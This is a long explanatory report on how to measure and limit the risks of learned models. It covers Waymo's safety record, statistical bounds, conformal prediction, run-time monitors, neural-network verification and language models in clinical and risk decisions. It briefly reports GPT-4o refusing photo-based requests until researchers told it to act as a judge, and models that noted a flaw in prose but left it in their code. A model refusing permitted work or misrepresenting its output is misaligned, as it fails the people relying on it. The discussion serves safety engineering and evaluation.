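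The best check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the institute examined about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes. Its researchers also judged for themselves which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

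A passenger can reasonably rely on the injury record for a trip across Phoenix, but not for a freeway trip, because Waymo leaves freeways out of its analysis. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide in May 2026 because its cars kept entering closed construction zones, and later resumed the trips. In November, after three of its cars drove into a closure on US 101, California banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company again stopped freeway trips nationwide.

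### When the sums stop working

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test data often come in clusters. A car camera recording 30 frames a second produces three million frames in 28 hours, but neighbouring frames are almost identical. If a pedestrian detector gets each ten-second scene either entirely right or entirely wrong, those frames amount to only 10,000 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about one in 3,300 scenes. Cars that share software can also fail together, as the three on US 101 did.

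The trials must also resemble later use. Suppose 1% of three million clean trials took place in snow. Those 30,000 trials show only that the model fails less than once in 10,000 snowy trips. If its owner moves it to a city where half of all trips are snowy, the upper bound on its overall failure rate rises to about one in 20,000, 50 times the bound from the original test. Waymo's analysis covers five metropolitan areas, none with much snow.

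Updates cause the most trouble because a new version is, strictly speaking, a different model. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the surest way to rule this out is another long run without failure. Waymo's repair after the May pause evidently didn't solve its problem with closed lanes. At its pace in the spring of 2026, Waymo would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles with one unchanged version, and it couldn't fix known faults during that time.

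Waymo instead pools the results from all its versions. It argues that studies of older safety technology did the same, and that separate results for each version would be too imprecise. It tests each release before use and relies on the pooled record to show that this process works. Pooling is reasonable if most versions are similar. Recent versions also count for more because they have driven more miles. But a dangerous new version could do a lot of harm before it noticeably changed an average over 271 million miles.

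### Simulation, near-misses and gradual release

Simulation lets engineers test software on rare events as often as they like. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once every 100,000 miles, and a car's software avoids the pedestrian in all of 30,000 independent simulations. The 95% upper bound on the rate of these collisions is then one per 10,000 encounters, or one per billion miles. Establishing the same bound on the road would take three billion miles without such a collision.

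The calculation covers only that hazard, and it depends on the simulator being realistic. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits something that makes the car fail once in 10,000 trips, the expected failure rate is at least one in a million trips, however many simulations the engineers run. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini concluded that, because cheap computing had made huge simulated tests possible, the main doubts would now be about the test equipment and the method for judging which answers are correct.

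Near-misses provide evidence sooner than deaths because they happen more often. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), Waymo reported 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. These incidents gave California enough evidence to act without waiting for a death. Near-misses are less useful for showing that a car is safe, because converting them into a death rate requires knowing how often such incidents lead to a death, and that may differ between human drivers and software.

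Gradual release is a way to gather evidence that can come only from use. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot schemes, with liability shared among companies, insurers, government and consumers, and rules that regulators revise as results arrive. Fewer cars are then on the road when a hidden fault appears, so there is time to stop before it causes more crashes, although the fault is no less likely to appear over a given number of miles.

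San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has told driverless car companies, "Prove it before you deploy it." Companies can rule out many faults before deployment, including poor handling of emergency vehicles, which was one of Lurie's concerns. But they can't prove a low death rate without deploying, so his rule would keep the cars off the road even if they would save lives. A regulator could instead require good evidence on injuries first and let the fleet grow only while the company publishes its crashes and mileage. American rules require companies to report crashes but not driverless miles, so the insurers' institute could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because Waymo volunteers its mileage.

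## How can a model be kept within safe limits?

Even after 271 million driverless miles, Waymo could not show that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Most builders have far less evidence, so they also need ways to limit the harm when a model is wrong. Some of these methods have mathematical guarantees, but only under conditions that may not hold in use.

### Declining to answer

A model abstains when it gives no answer and passes the case to a person or a fallback. Builders usually set a minimum confidence and refer every case below it.

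| Model's confidence | Scans | Model's errors | Doctor's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | 12 | 18 |
| 80% to 95% | 250 | 30 | 20 |
| Below 80% | 150 | 58 | 30 |

On 1,000 scans, the model alone makes 100 errors and the doctor alone makes 68. If the hospital refers every scan on which the model's confidence is below 80% to the doctor, the model answers 850 and is wrong on 4.9% of them, about half its original error rate. But the doctor makes 30 errors on the 150 hard scans, so the total is 72, slightly worse than the doctor alone. If the hospital refers every scan below 95%, the model answers 600 with a 2% error rate, and the total falls to 62. A low error rate on the scans the model answers can therefore mislead a hospital, because it leaves out the doctor's errors on the referred scans.

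The best cut-off depends on costs, as a treatment threshold does. Let $C$ be the cost of a wrong answer and $r$ the cost of a referral, including the doctor's time and the doctor's own mistakes. At confidence $p$, answering is cheaper than referring when

$$(1-p)\,C<r,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>1-\frac{r}{C}$$

If a wrong answer costs 20 times as much as a referral, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 95%.

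Abstention works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated on new cases. A network can be very confident about a scan unlike any in its training data. Abstention would not have protected the pneumonia patients with asthma either, because a model could have been confident and well calibrated about their low risk in hospital.

### Conformal prediction

A model can also give a list of possible answers long enough to include the right one most of the time. Conformal prediction is a way to build such lists. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it gives rigorous error bounds with no assumptions about the model and minimal assumptions about the data.

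The simplest version needs a trained model and some labelled cases not used in training, called calibration cases. Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration cases and wants the list of possible diagnoses to omit the true one for at most 10% of patients.

1. For each of the 99 patients, take the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the model considered the truth unlikely.
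2. Sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the cut-off. With $n$ cases and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the position is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, which here is $100\times 0.9=90$.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.70, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. For a patient with an 85% probability of pneumonia, the list contains only pneumonia. If the model gives 45% to pneumonia, 40% to heart failure and 15% to a blood clot, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure.

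The guarantee requires the 99 patients and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that any order of the 100 is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Whenever it is, the true diagnosis is on the list. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the lists will be too long to be useful.

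The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose a tenth of the patients are children, and their lists contain the true diagnosis only 45% of the time. If the figure for adults is 95%, the overall figure is still 90%. The hospital could calibrate separately for children, but only if it has enough labelled cases, and it can't do this for every individual. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee the same coverage for each kind of patient when the data could follow any continuous distribution.

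The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With 99 cases, a particular hospital's coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Conformal prediction still needs many cases when errors must be rare. Allowing only one error in a million takes at least 999,999 calibration cases.

Even if 90% of a model's lists of possible diagnoses include the correct one, lists with only one diagnosis may be right less often, which a doctor might not realize. Suppose 60 of 100 patients get a single diagnosis and eight of those are wrong, while two of the other 40 patients get lists that omit the correct one. The overall error rate is 10%, but 13% of the single diagnoses are wrong.

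Distribution shift breaks the guarantee, because new patients are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Some versions correct for a change in the mix of patients by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new patients. This works only if the hospital knows how the mix has changed and patients with the same inputs still have the same chance of each diagnosis, which would not be true if a new disease appeared.

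### A simple controller in reserve

In run-time assurance, a learned controller operates a machine while a simple program checks whether the machine is approaching a dangerous state. If it is, the program switches control to a backup that engineers have verified separately. The learned controller can be however complex its builders want, because the safety argument doesn't depend on it.

The imaginary campus shuttle bus travels at 5 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop, 5 while the system reacts and 5 while the brakes slow it. A separate sensor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second. The bus can travel half a metre between measurements, so the backup must brake whenever the measured distance is 10.5 metres or less. Whatever the learned controller does, the bus will then stop before it reaches any stationary obstacle that the sensor measures correctly, provided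 the bus keeps to its speed limit and the brakes work as expected.

Ice could halve the braking force. The bus would cover 5 metres before the brakes acted and then need 10 metres to brake, or 15 in all, so 10.5 metres would be too short. It would also be too short if a cyclist were riding towards the bus. Engineers can use a larger margin, but then the bus will brake more often for no reason, which Uber's engineers were trying to avoid.

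Run-time assurance also needs a safe fallback. Stopping is usually possible for a shuttle bus but not for an aircraft in flight. Even pulling over can be dangerous, as the Cruise crash showed. The fallback therefore needs its own testing in the unusual situations where it will take over. Its simplicity is a great advantage because it makes a low failure rate easier to show.

### Proving what a network will do

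Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has some property for every permitted input, including untested ones. The standard example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that the system's developers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. A prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that needed less than three megabytes.

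Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so it could still give a dangerous instruction between the tested points.

Each network has 300 units called ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

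$$\text{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$$

If engineers knew which of the 300 ReLUs were positive, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and a standard method called simplex could search it for a violation. But there are $2^{300}$ combinations of positive and zero ReLUs, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues extended simplex so that it splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. The bounds on the inputs often show that a ReLU must be positive or must be zero, which eliminates a huge number of combinations at once. The search may find a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the property. If it rules out every possibility instead, the property holds.

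| Property | Networks | Result | Time for finished checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never scores worse than a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, four unfinished | 110 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
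| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row showed a real disagreement between the network and the original table, which had also appeared in simulations. The developers planned to fix it by retraining the network. Another property failed in 35 networks, but the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the property had been too strict.

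None of this proves that aircraft following the advice will avoid each other. That would require correct sensor readings and a proof about how the aircraft move after each instruction. The software also used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee correct results.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Verification tools have become much faster. Researchers compare them in a yearly competition that includes 186 checks on the ACAS Xu networks. Some of these checks originally took days or never finished. In 2025, the organisers allowed just under two minutes for each check (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A year later, three tools settled all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The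 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). One of them, vibecheck, came second overall, and its creators had made it in two months with an AI coding agent.

The tools can also handle much larger networks, at least for some properties. In 2026 the winning tool completed all 18 checks on an image classifier with 138 million adjustable numbers. Each check tested whether limited changes to the pixels could change the classification. Small networks can also be hard to check. The same tool proved 123 of 200 properties on two networks that had only about 70,000 adjustable numbers each but used the transformer design found in language models. A lower-ranked tool reported proofs for all 200, but it had given ten wrong answers on other tasks.

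Verification tools have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, and even the winner gave one. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that worked on one computer but not on another because of rounding. A long-term goal of the competition is to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. A regulator should probably want such proofs before relying on a tool's answers.

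The harder problem is stating what to prove. ACAS Xu's inputs are measurements, so an engineer can define "directly ahead" with a few inequalities, but nobody can write a formula that picks out every image of a person pushing a bicycle. Image checks therefore usually test whether small changes to one photograph would alter the network's answer. A network that mistakes the person for a shadow could pass such a check if it made the same mistake on every altered version.

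Proofs are even harder for models that process text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of 20 fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a tool that can only query a language model might have to try every one, so a proof is practical only for sets of text with a structure that the tool can exploit. On a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified only one behaviour, closing quotation marks. The proof covered a specially constructed version of the model and a specified set of prompts, and the researchers found a counterexample outside that set.

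### Monitoring a model in use

Some unfamiliar inputs are easy to catch. If a model was trained on data from adults, a range check can reject a record that gives the patient's age as three. Unfamiliar images are harder to catch. Software can compare a neural network's internal summary of an image with its summaries of the training images, and flag the image if they differ greatly. This check isn't guaranteed to catch every unfamiliar image, because the network may summarise one much like a familiar image.

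Base rates are a problem here too. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of ordinary inputs. Fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct. This may be one reason for the difficulty in setting alert thresholds that practitioners reported to Naveed and colleagues, who also cite a survey of 188 practitioners which found that most models in use had no monitoring.

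Builders can look for drift by comparing this month's inputs with the training data. If patients' average age rises from 55 to 70, they should investigate, although the model may still work well. But they can miss a decline in accuracy when the inputs look the same. Suppose a new treatment halves the death rate from a disease. Patients' ages and test results are the same as before, but the death risks the model predicts are now twice as high as they should be.

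Only outcomes reveal that kind of error, and they may take a long time to arrive. If a model that predicts death within a year starts to fail in January, the complete results for January's patients won't be available until the following January. Even then, if the model predicted five deaths among 100 patients and eight died, the difference could easily be chance. For jailed defendants, the predicted outcome can never be observed. A hospital can check sooner by asking doctors to review a random sample of cases each month, but this measures only agreement with doctors, as the studies of Watson for Oncology did.

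A monitor protects people only if somebody acts on its alarms. Before release, the organisation should decide which alarms require switching the model off, who can do so at night, and how staff will work without it. Some staff may need regular practice at working without the model.

### Giving the model less to do

Builders can often prevent a harmful error more reliably by removing the model's ability to make it than by relying on the model to avoid it. If an insulin pump can't deliver more than two units an hour, an error in the model can't cause a dose of 20 units. The pump should also have a daily limit, because 24 maximum hourly doses in a row could be just as dangerous.

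Making actions reversible helps in a similar way. A bank can delay a suspicious payment for an hour while it contacts the customer. A court could use a risk score only to recommend release, never jail. The score could then lead to some wrongful releases, but not to jail for anyone who would otherwise have gone home. That protection would disappear if judges started to treat the lack of a recommendation as a warning.

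Developers can also limit where and when the model operates. The shuttle bus might run only on campus, in daylight and at low speed, which makes it much easier to collect data on everything it is likely to encounter. But conditions can change inside a fixed area. Waymo's cars were restricted to approved freeways and still drove into temporary construction closures.

All these limits make a system less useful. A bus that can't run at night is no help to students leaving the library at ten. For a new model the limits are usually still worthwhile, because the operator can relax them after collecting evidence but can't undo an accident.

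### How aviation combines these methods

Aviation regulators are trying to combine several of these methods in one approval process. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) set out its approach to learned components in a paper for a September 2026 conference. It says developers should declare the conditions in which a component will operate, test it across those conditions, and link the results to the aircraft's safety assessment. After approval, someone must watch for drift, declining performance and unexpected behaviour. The amount of evidence required should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the component. EASA also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

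An air taxi might have a camera and a network that looks for people on the landing pad. Its makers could declare that the network works only in daylight and between certain heights. Simple monitors would check the light and height, and another monitor would look for images unlike the training data. Outside the declared conditions, the system would give no reading and the pilot would decide without it. The makers could also let the network call off a landing but never approve one. If the network then missed a person, the landing would be no more dangerous than one without the network, as long as the pilot kept looking.

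Such layers protect less if the same conditions defeat several of them. Separately written versions of one program have failed together in this way. A person in dark clothes on dark tarmac, for example, may be hard for both the network and the pilot to see.

EASA sorts systems by their role. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems make some decisions under human oversight, and Level 3 systems can operate with little or no human involvement at the time. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025), these cover Levels 1 and 2 and include supervised and unsupervised learning. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework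 to the rules for each part of aviation.

Guidance for more autonomous systems is still in draft. In June 2026 EASA released a paper that extends its guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The comment period closed in August. Manufacturers don't have to wait for final rules, because EASA has already applied its earlier papers to individual projects through special conditions.

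The industry standard is also unfinished. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on learned components since 2019. In August 2025, the committee aimed to publish its main standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). By October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in 2027.

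*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not specify which tools and processes manufacturers should use to meet its objectives. That seems sensible while verification tools are improving quickly, but it means that a manufacturer may not know whether its evidence is good enough until late in a project. EASA therefore recommends early technical discussions.

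### Which methods suit which models?

| Method | Controllers | Risk scores | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Only if a fallback can act in time | Good fit | Needs a reliable measure of confidence |
| Conformal prediction | Difficult, because successive moments are alike | Good fit with recent labels | Possible for a fixed list of answers |
| Run-time assurance | Good fit | Rarely possible | Possible for actions with clear limits |
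| Formal verification | Small networks with few inputs | Easy for simple scores | Very narrow behaviours so far |
| Monitoring | Near-misses appear quickly | Outcomes are late or missing | People must review samples of text |
| Narrowing the task | Limit speed, area and weather | Limit what a score can trigger | Limit what the model can do unaided |

Controllers can have the strongest safeguards because engineers can often describe danger with a few measurements, such as distance and speed. A risk score for child neglect has no such measurable boundary between safe and unsafe, and no backup program can supply the right decision. But caseworkers usually have more time than a driver does, so the agency can refer uncertain cases to them. Simple scores are also easy to verify. Anyone can read the ATRIA card and confirm that an extra risk factor never lowers the total.

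Language models are the hardest to keep within limits because they accept and produce almost any text. One approach is to put a small, verified filter in front of them. The 2026 competition included 1,080 checks on small networks that recognise certain sentences, such as medical questions or a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. Each check tested whether a network would still recognise a sentence after rewording. The best tools proved that it would in 418 checks and found counterexamples in the other 662. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not match any real sentence, so the filters might do better in practice. But the proofs don't cover the separate language model that turned the sentences into numbers.

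A language model's actions are easier to limit than its advice. If a model drafts prescriptions, ordinary pharmacy software can reject any dose above the maximum for that drug, but it can't check whether the patient needed the drug.

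## Are general-purpose language models fit for high-stakes decisions?

A clinic that takes advice from a language model needs evidence that the advice is good, because no software filter can check whether a patient needed a drug. This evidence is easier to get for a model built for one task. A hospital can compare the scores from Epic's sepsis alarm, for example, with records of who had sepsis. A language model can both draft referral letters and suggest treatments for malaria, and each use needs a separate test.

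A language model's answer can also depend on how someone words the question. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, describe two people who typed very similar accounts of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, an often fatal bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

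Language models' wrong answers are usually as fluent as their right ones, which makes errors harder to spot. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a clinic may be using a different model from the one researchers tested.

### AI Consult in Kenya

The most complete record of a language model in routine care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi that uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and spend a supervised year as interns before they diagnose and prescribe on their own.

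In the first version, launched in February 2024, a clinician pressed a button to get comments from an OpenAI model. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when the tool ran on GPT-4o. They judged that 115 of the responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful advice, and that clinicians had adopted at least part of it in 67 of those cases. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm.

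Some of the errors occurred because the model missed local context. It expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although slightly lower readings are expected at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

The reviewers also had safety concerns about 547 of the clinicians' own notes before the model added anything, and the tool helped to remove or reduce the risk in 118 of these. More cases therefore improved than got worse, but the net effect on safety depends on how serious each error was.

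Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 to run in the background and show a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red signal before continuing. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without this version. Independent doctors who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. A more serious problem is that the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which could make their care look better in the notes than it was. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

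Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, again running on GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis.

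Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment could reverse the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is too uncertain to establish a benefit.

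The trial's designers planned for a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so the trial could easily miss a smaller benefit. Fourteen days may also be too short for some missed diagnoses to show up as failures. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and says that without AI Consult she would have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed it, the child might have seemed well for the next fourteen days, and a trial like this one would not have recorded a failure.

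Reviewers in the trial attributed no serious harm to the tool. Assuming they recognised every case, the absence of such harm among 4,693 patients gives an upper 95% confidence bound of about one in 1,600, by the rule of three. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so a rate at that bound would mean about four serious harms a week. Agweyu and colleagues say detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

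A purpose-built model has done better in a trial of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a 15,965-patient trial in which software read heart traces and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings had died, compared with 4.3% of the rest, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The software had one task, and its patients were ill enough for a change in the death rate to show, whereas only six patients died in the whole Penda trial. A tool that helps a little with many mostly mild complaints may be useful even though its benefit is very hard to prove.

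### Doctors, patients and chatbots

Most comparisons of language models with doctors use written cases. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025) pooled 83 studies published up to June 2024 in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*. The models diagnosed correctly 52.1% of the time. They were about as accurate as non-expert doctors, while experts were 15.8 percentage points more accurate. Takita and colleagues rated 63 of the studies at high risk of bias, mainly because the tests were small or because only the developers knew what the models had been trained on. Published cases may have been in the training data, which is a form of leakage. Most of the studies tested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

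Later models have done better. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, a language model matched or outperformed attending physicians at the early decision points of real emergency cases, according to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026). Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, had not expected it to work so well. His colleague Peter Brodeur warned that a model might name the right diagnosis but also suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

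Evidence on whether language models recommend unnecessary tests is mixed. Cheng (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. But in a study described in The Jewish Chronicle's *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*, models advised against unnecessary tests and treatments in 94.6% of cases. They did worse where doctors disagree, recommending a needless ultrasound for 42.8% of small thyroid lumps found by chance. Different chatbots recommended unnecessary tests at rates from under 10% to 80% on identical cases, so a hospital can't assume that one chatbot will avoid unnecessary tests because another does.

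Google has tried its medical chatbot, AMIE, on real patients at a Boston hospital. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that 98 people used it before an urgent primary-care appointment, while clinicians watched and could intervene. The clinicians never had to stop a conversation for safety, though they found one invented statement and added clarifications in five cases. These results are encouraging, but with only 98 conversations, the true rate of dangerous ones could be as high as 3%. Portfolio's *Meglepő klinikai vizsgálat* (2026) reports that Google has since begun a nationwide trial comparing visits with and without AI.

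The results are much worse when people use a chatbot without a clinician. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and how urgently they should seek care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. When the models were given the scenarios directly, their answers included a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models named one less than 35% of the time. They did worse at this than the people without the models, and no better at judging urgency.

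The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16, the person's first message left out information the model needed. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, people often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures. A developer who reports only these results has therefore not shown that the public can use the model safely.

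Newer chatbots may ask better questions, but they still make dangerous mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, and many of the answers were accurate and safe. But all three models made major safety errors, especially in acute cases, where some answers understated how urgent an emergency was.

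### Predictions about people

Language models can also write the code for an ordinary risk score. Agencies without statisticians could then adopt learned models, so it matters whether the score predicts the right outcome. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested this with 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The same problem made pneumonia patients with asthma look safe. Suppose a child-protection agency has records of 100 similar families. It investigated 80 of them and later received new reports about eight. It did not investigate the other 20, and later received new reports about eight of those too. A model fitted to all the records would estimate a 16% risk of a new report for such a family. But a screener deciding whether to leave a family alone needs the risk without an investigation, which is 40%. One solution is to fit the model only to families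 the agency did not investigate. This works if the records contain everything that influenced both the agency's choice and the outcome, and if the agency left some families of each kind alone.

Zhang and Coston asked older and newer language models to write code in three settings, with varying amounts of guidance. The older group included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the newer group included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often the code aimed at the right outcome.

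| Setting | Older models, no guidance | Newer models, no guidance | Older models, setting explained | Newer models, setting explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Health care | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
| Job training | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

In the two right-hand columns, the request explained in plain language, without statistical terms, how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions. That was enough for the newer language models to produce the right model. But an analyst who knows to explain this has already solved much of the problem. Analysts who don't know to explain it are the ones who need help, and they would usually have got the wrong model for child protection or health care.

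The written explanations were not a reliable safeguard. Without guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-protection responses mentioned the problem in the text but left it in the code. Many of these included a clear warning that a careful reader could act on, but not every reader will. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which expert analysts followed their AI agents' randomly assigned preferences in 86% of study-design choices.

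There is less evidence on using language models to predict a person's future directly. In 2024, Mallari and colleagues compared GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo with COMPAS, and the language models' answers changed for reasons that should not matter. Adding a photograph to the description made the predictions more accurate, apparently regardless of what the photograph showed. GPT-4o refused most requests that included photographs until the researchers added an instruction to act as a judge.

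These models are now old, but a newer study found a related weakness. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (September 2026) compared how well ChatGPT and two intensive-care specialists predicted which patients would lose blood supply to part of the brain after a bleed. In the main analysis, the model ranked patients' risks about as well as the specialists did. But its stated confidence did not reliably indicate whether it was right, so a hospital could not safely use it to decide which cases to refer to a doctor.

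### What the developers say

Developers have been more cautious about these uses than some of their customers. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole, changing only the person's age, race and sex. They found that the model favoured women and most non-white groups, and was less favourable to people over 60 (*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, 2023). Telling the model that discrimination was illegal removed most of these differences. The researchers still wrote that good results on their tests would not be enough to justify using a model in high-risk decisions. Each case was described in only a paragraph, and the tests did not measure whether the decisions were right.

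Their caution was justified. Mallari and colleagues found that a similar instruction could make other models predict reoffending for far fewer defendants. Defendants might welcome that, but the predictions would be much less useful to a court.

The companies' terms of use also restrict high-stakes uses. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, housing and medicine without human review. They also barred tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Google's policy of December 2024 barred automated decisions in similar areas that damage people's rights, unless a person supervised them. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review advice to consumers on matters such as health care, law and insurance.

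All three policies depend heavily on human review, and none sets a maximum error rate. Tamkin and colleagues had warned that putting a person in an advisory role is not a sufficient safeguard by itself. A hospital with a poor model and a hurried reviewer might comply and still harm patients. OpenAI described the clinicians at Penda as "fully in control". They could reject bad advice, but they also rejected a lot of good advice. In the randomised trial, experts judged 918 of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice completely in only 195 cases, and the experts thought that 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

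In February 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of Defense over how the department could use Claude. During the dispute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most advanced models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. He did not reject such weapons on principle. OpenAI, which announced its own agreement with the department that month, also said its models would not direct autonomous weapons.

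Low base rates make this use demanding. If a system classifies 10,000 people, of whom 100 are enemy fighters, and is right about 99% of each group, it will pick out 99 fighters and 99 civilians. That accuracy would be very good on most tests, yet half the people selected for attack would be civilians. An enemy would also try to deceive the system, so its accuracy in battle could be lower than in any test. Better models could eventually overcome objections based on reliability, but only if someone could measure their errors under those conditions.

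### Old trials and new models

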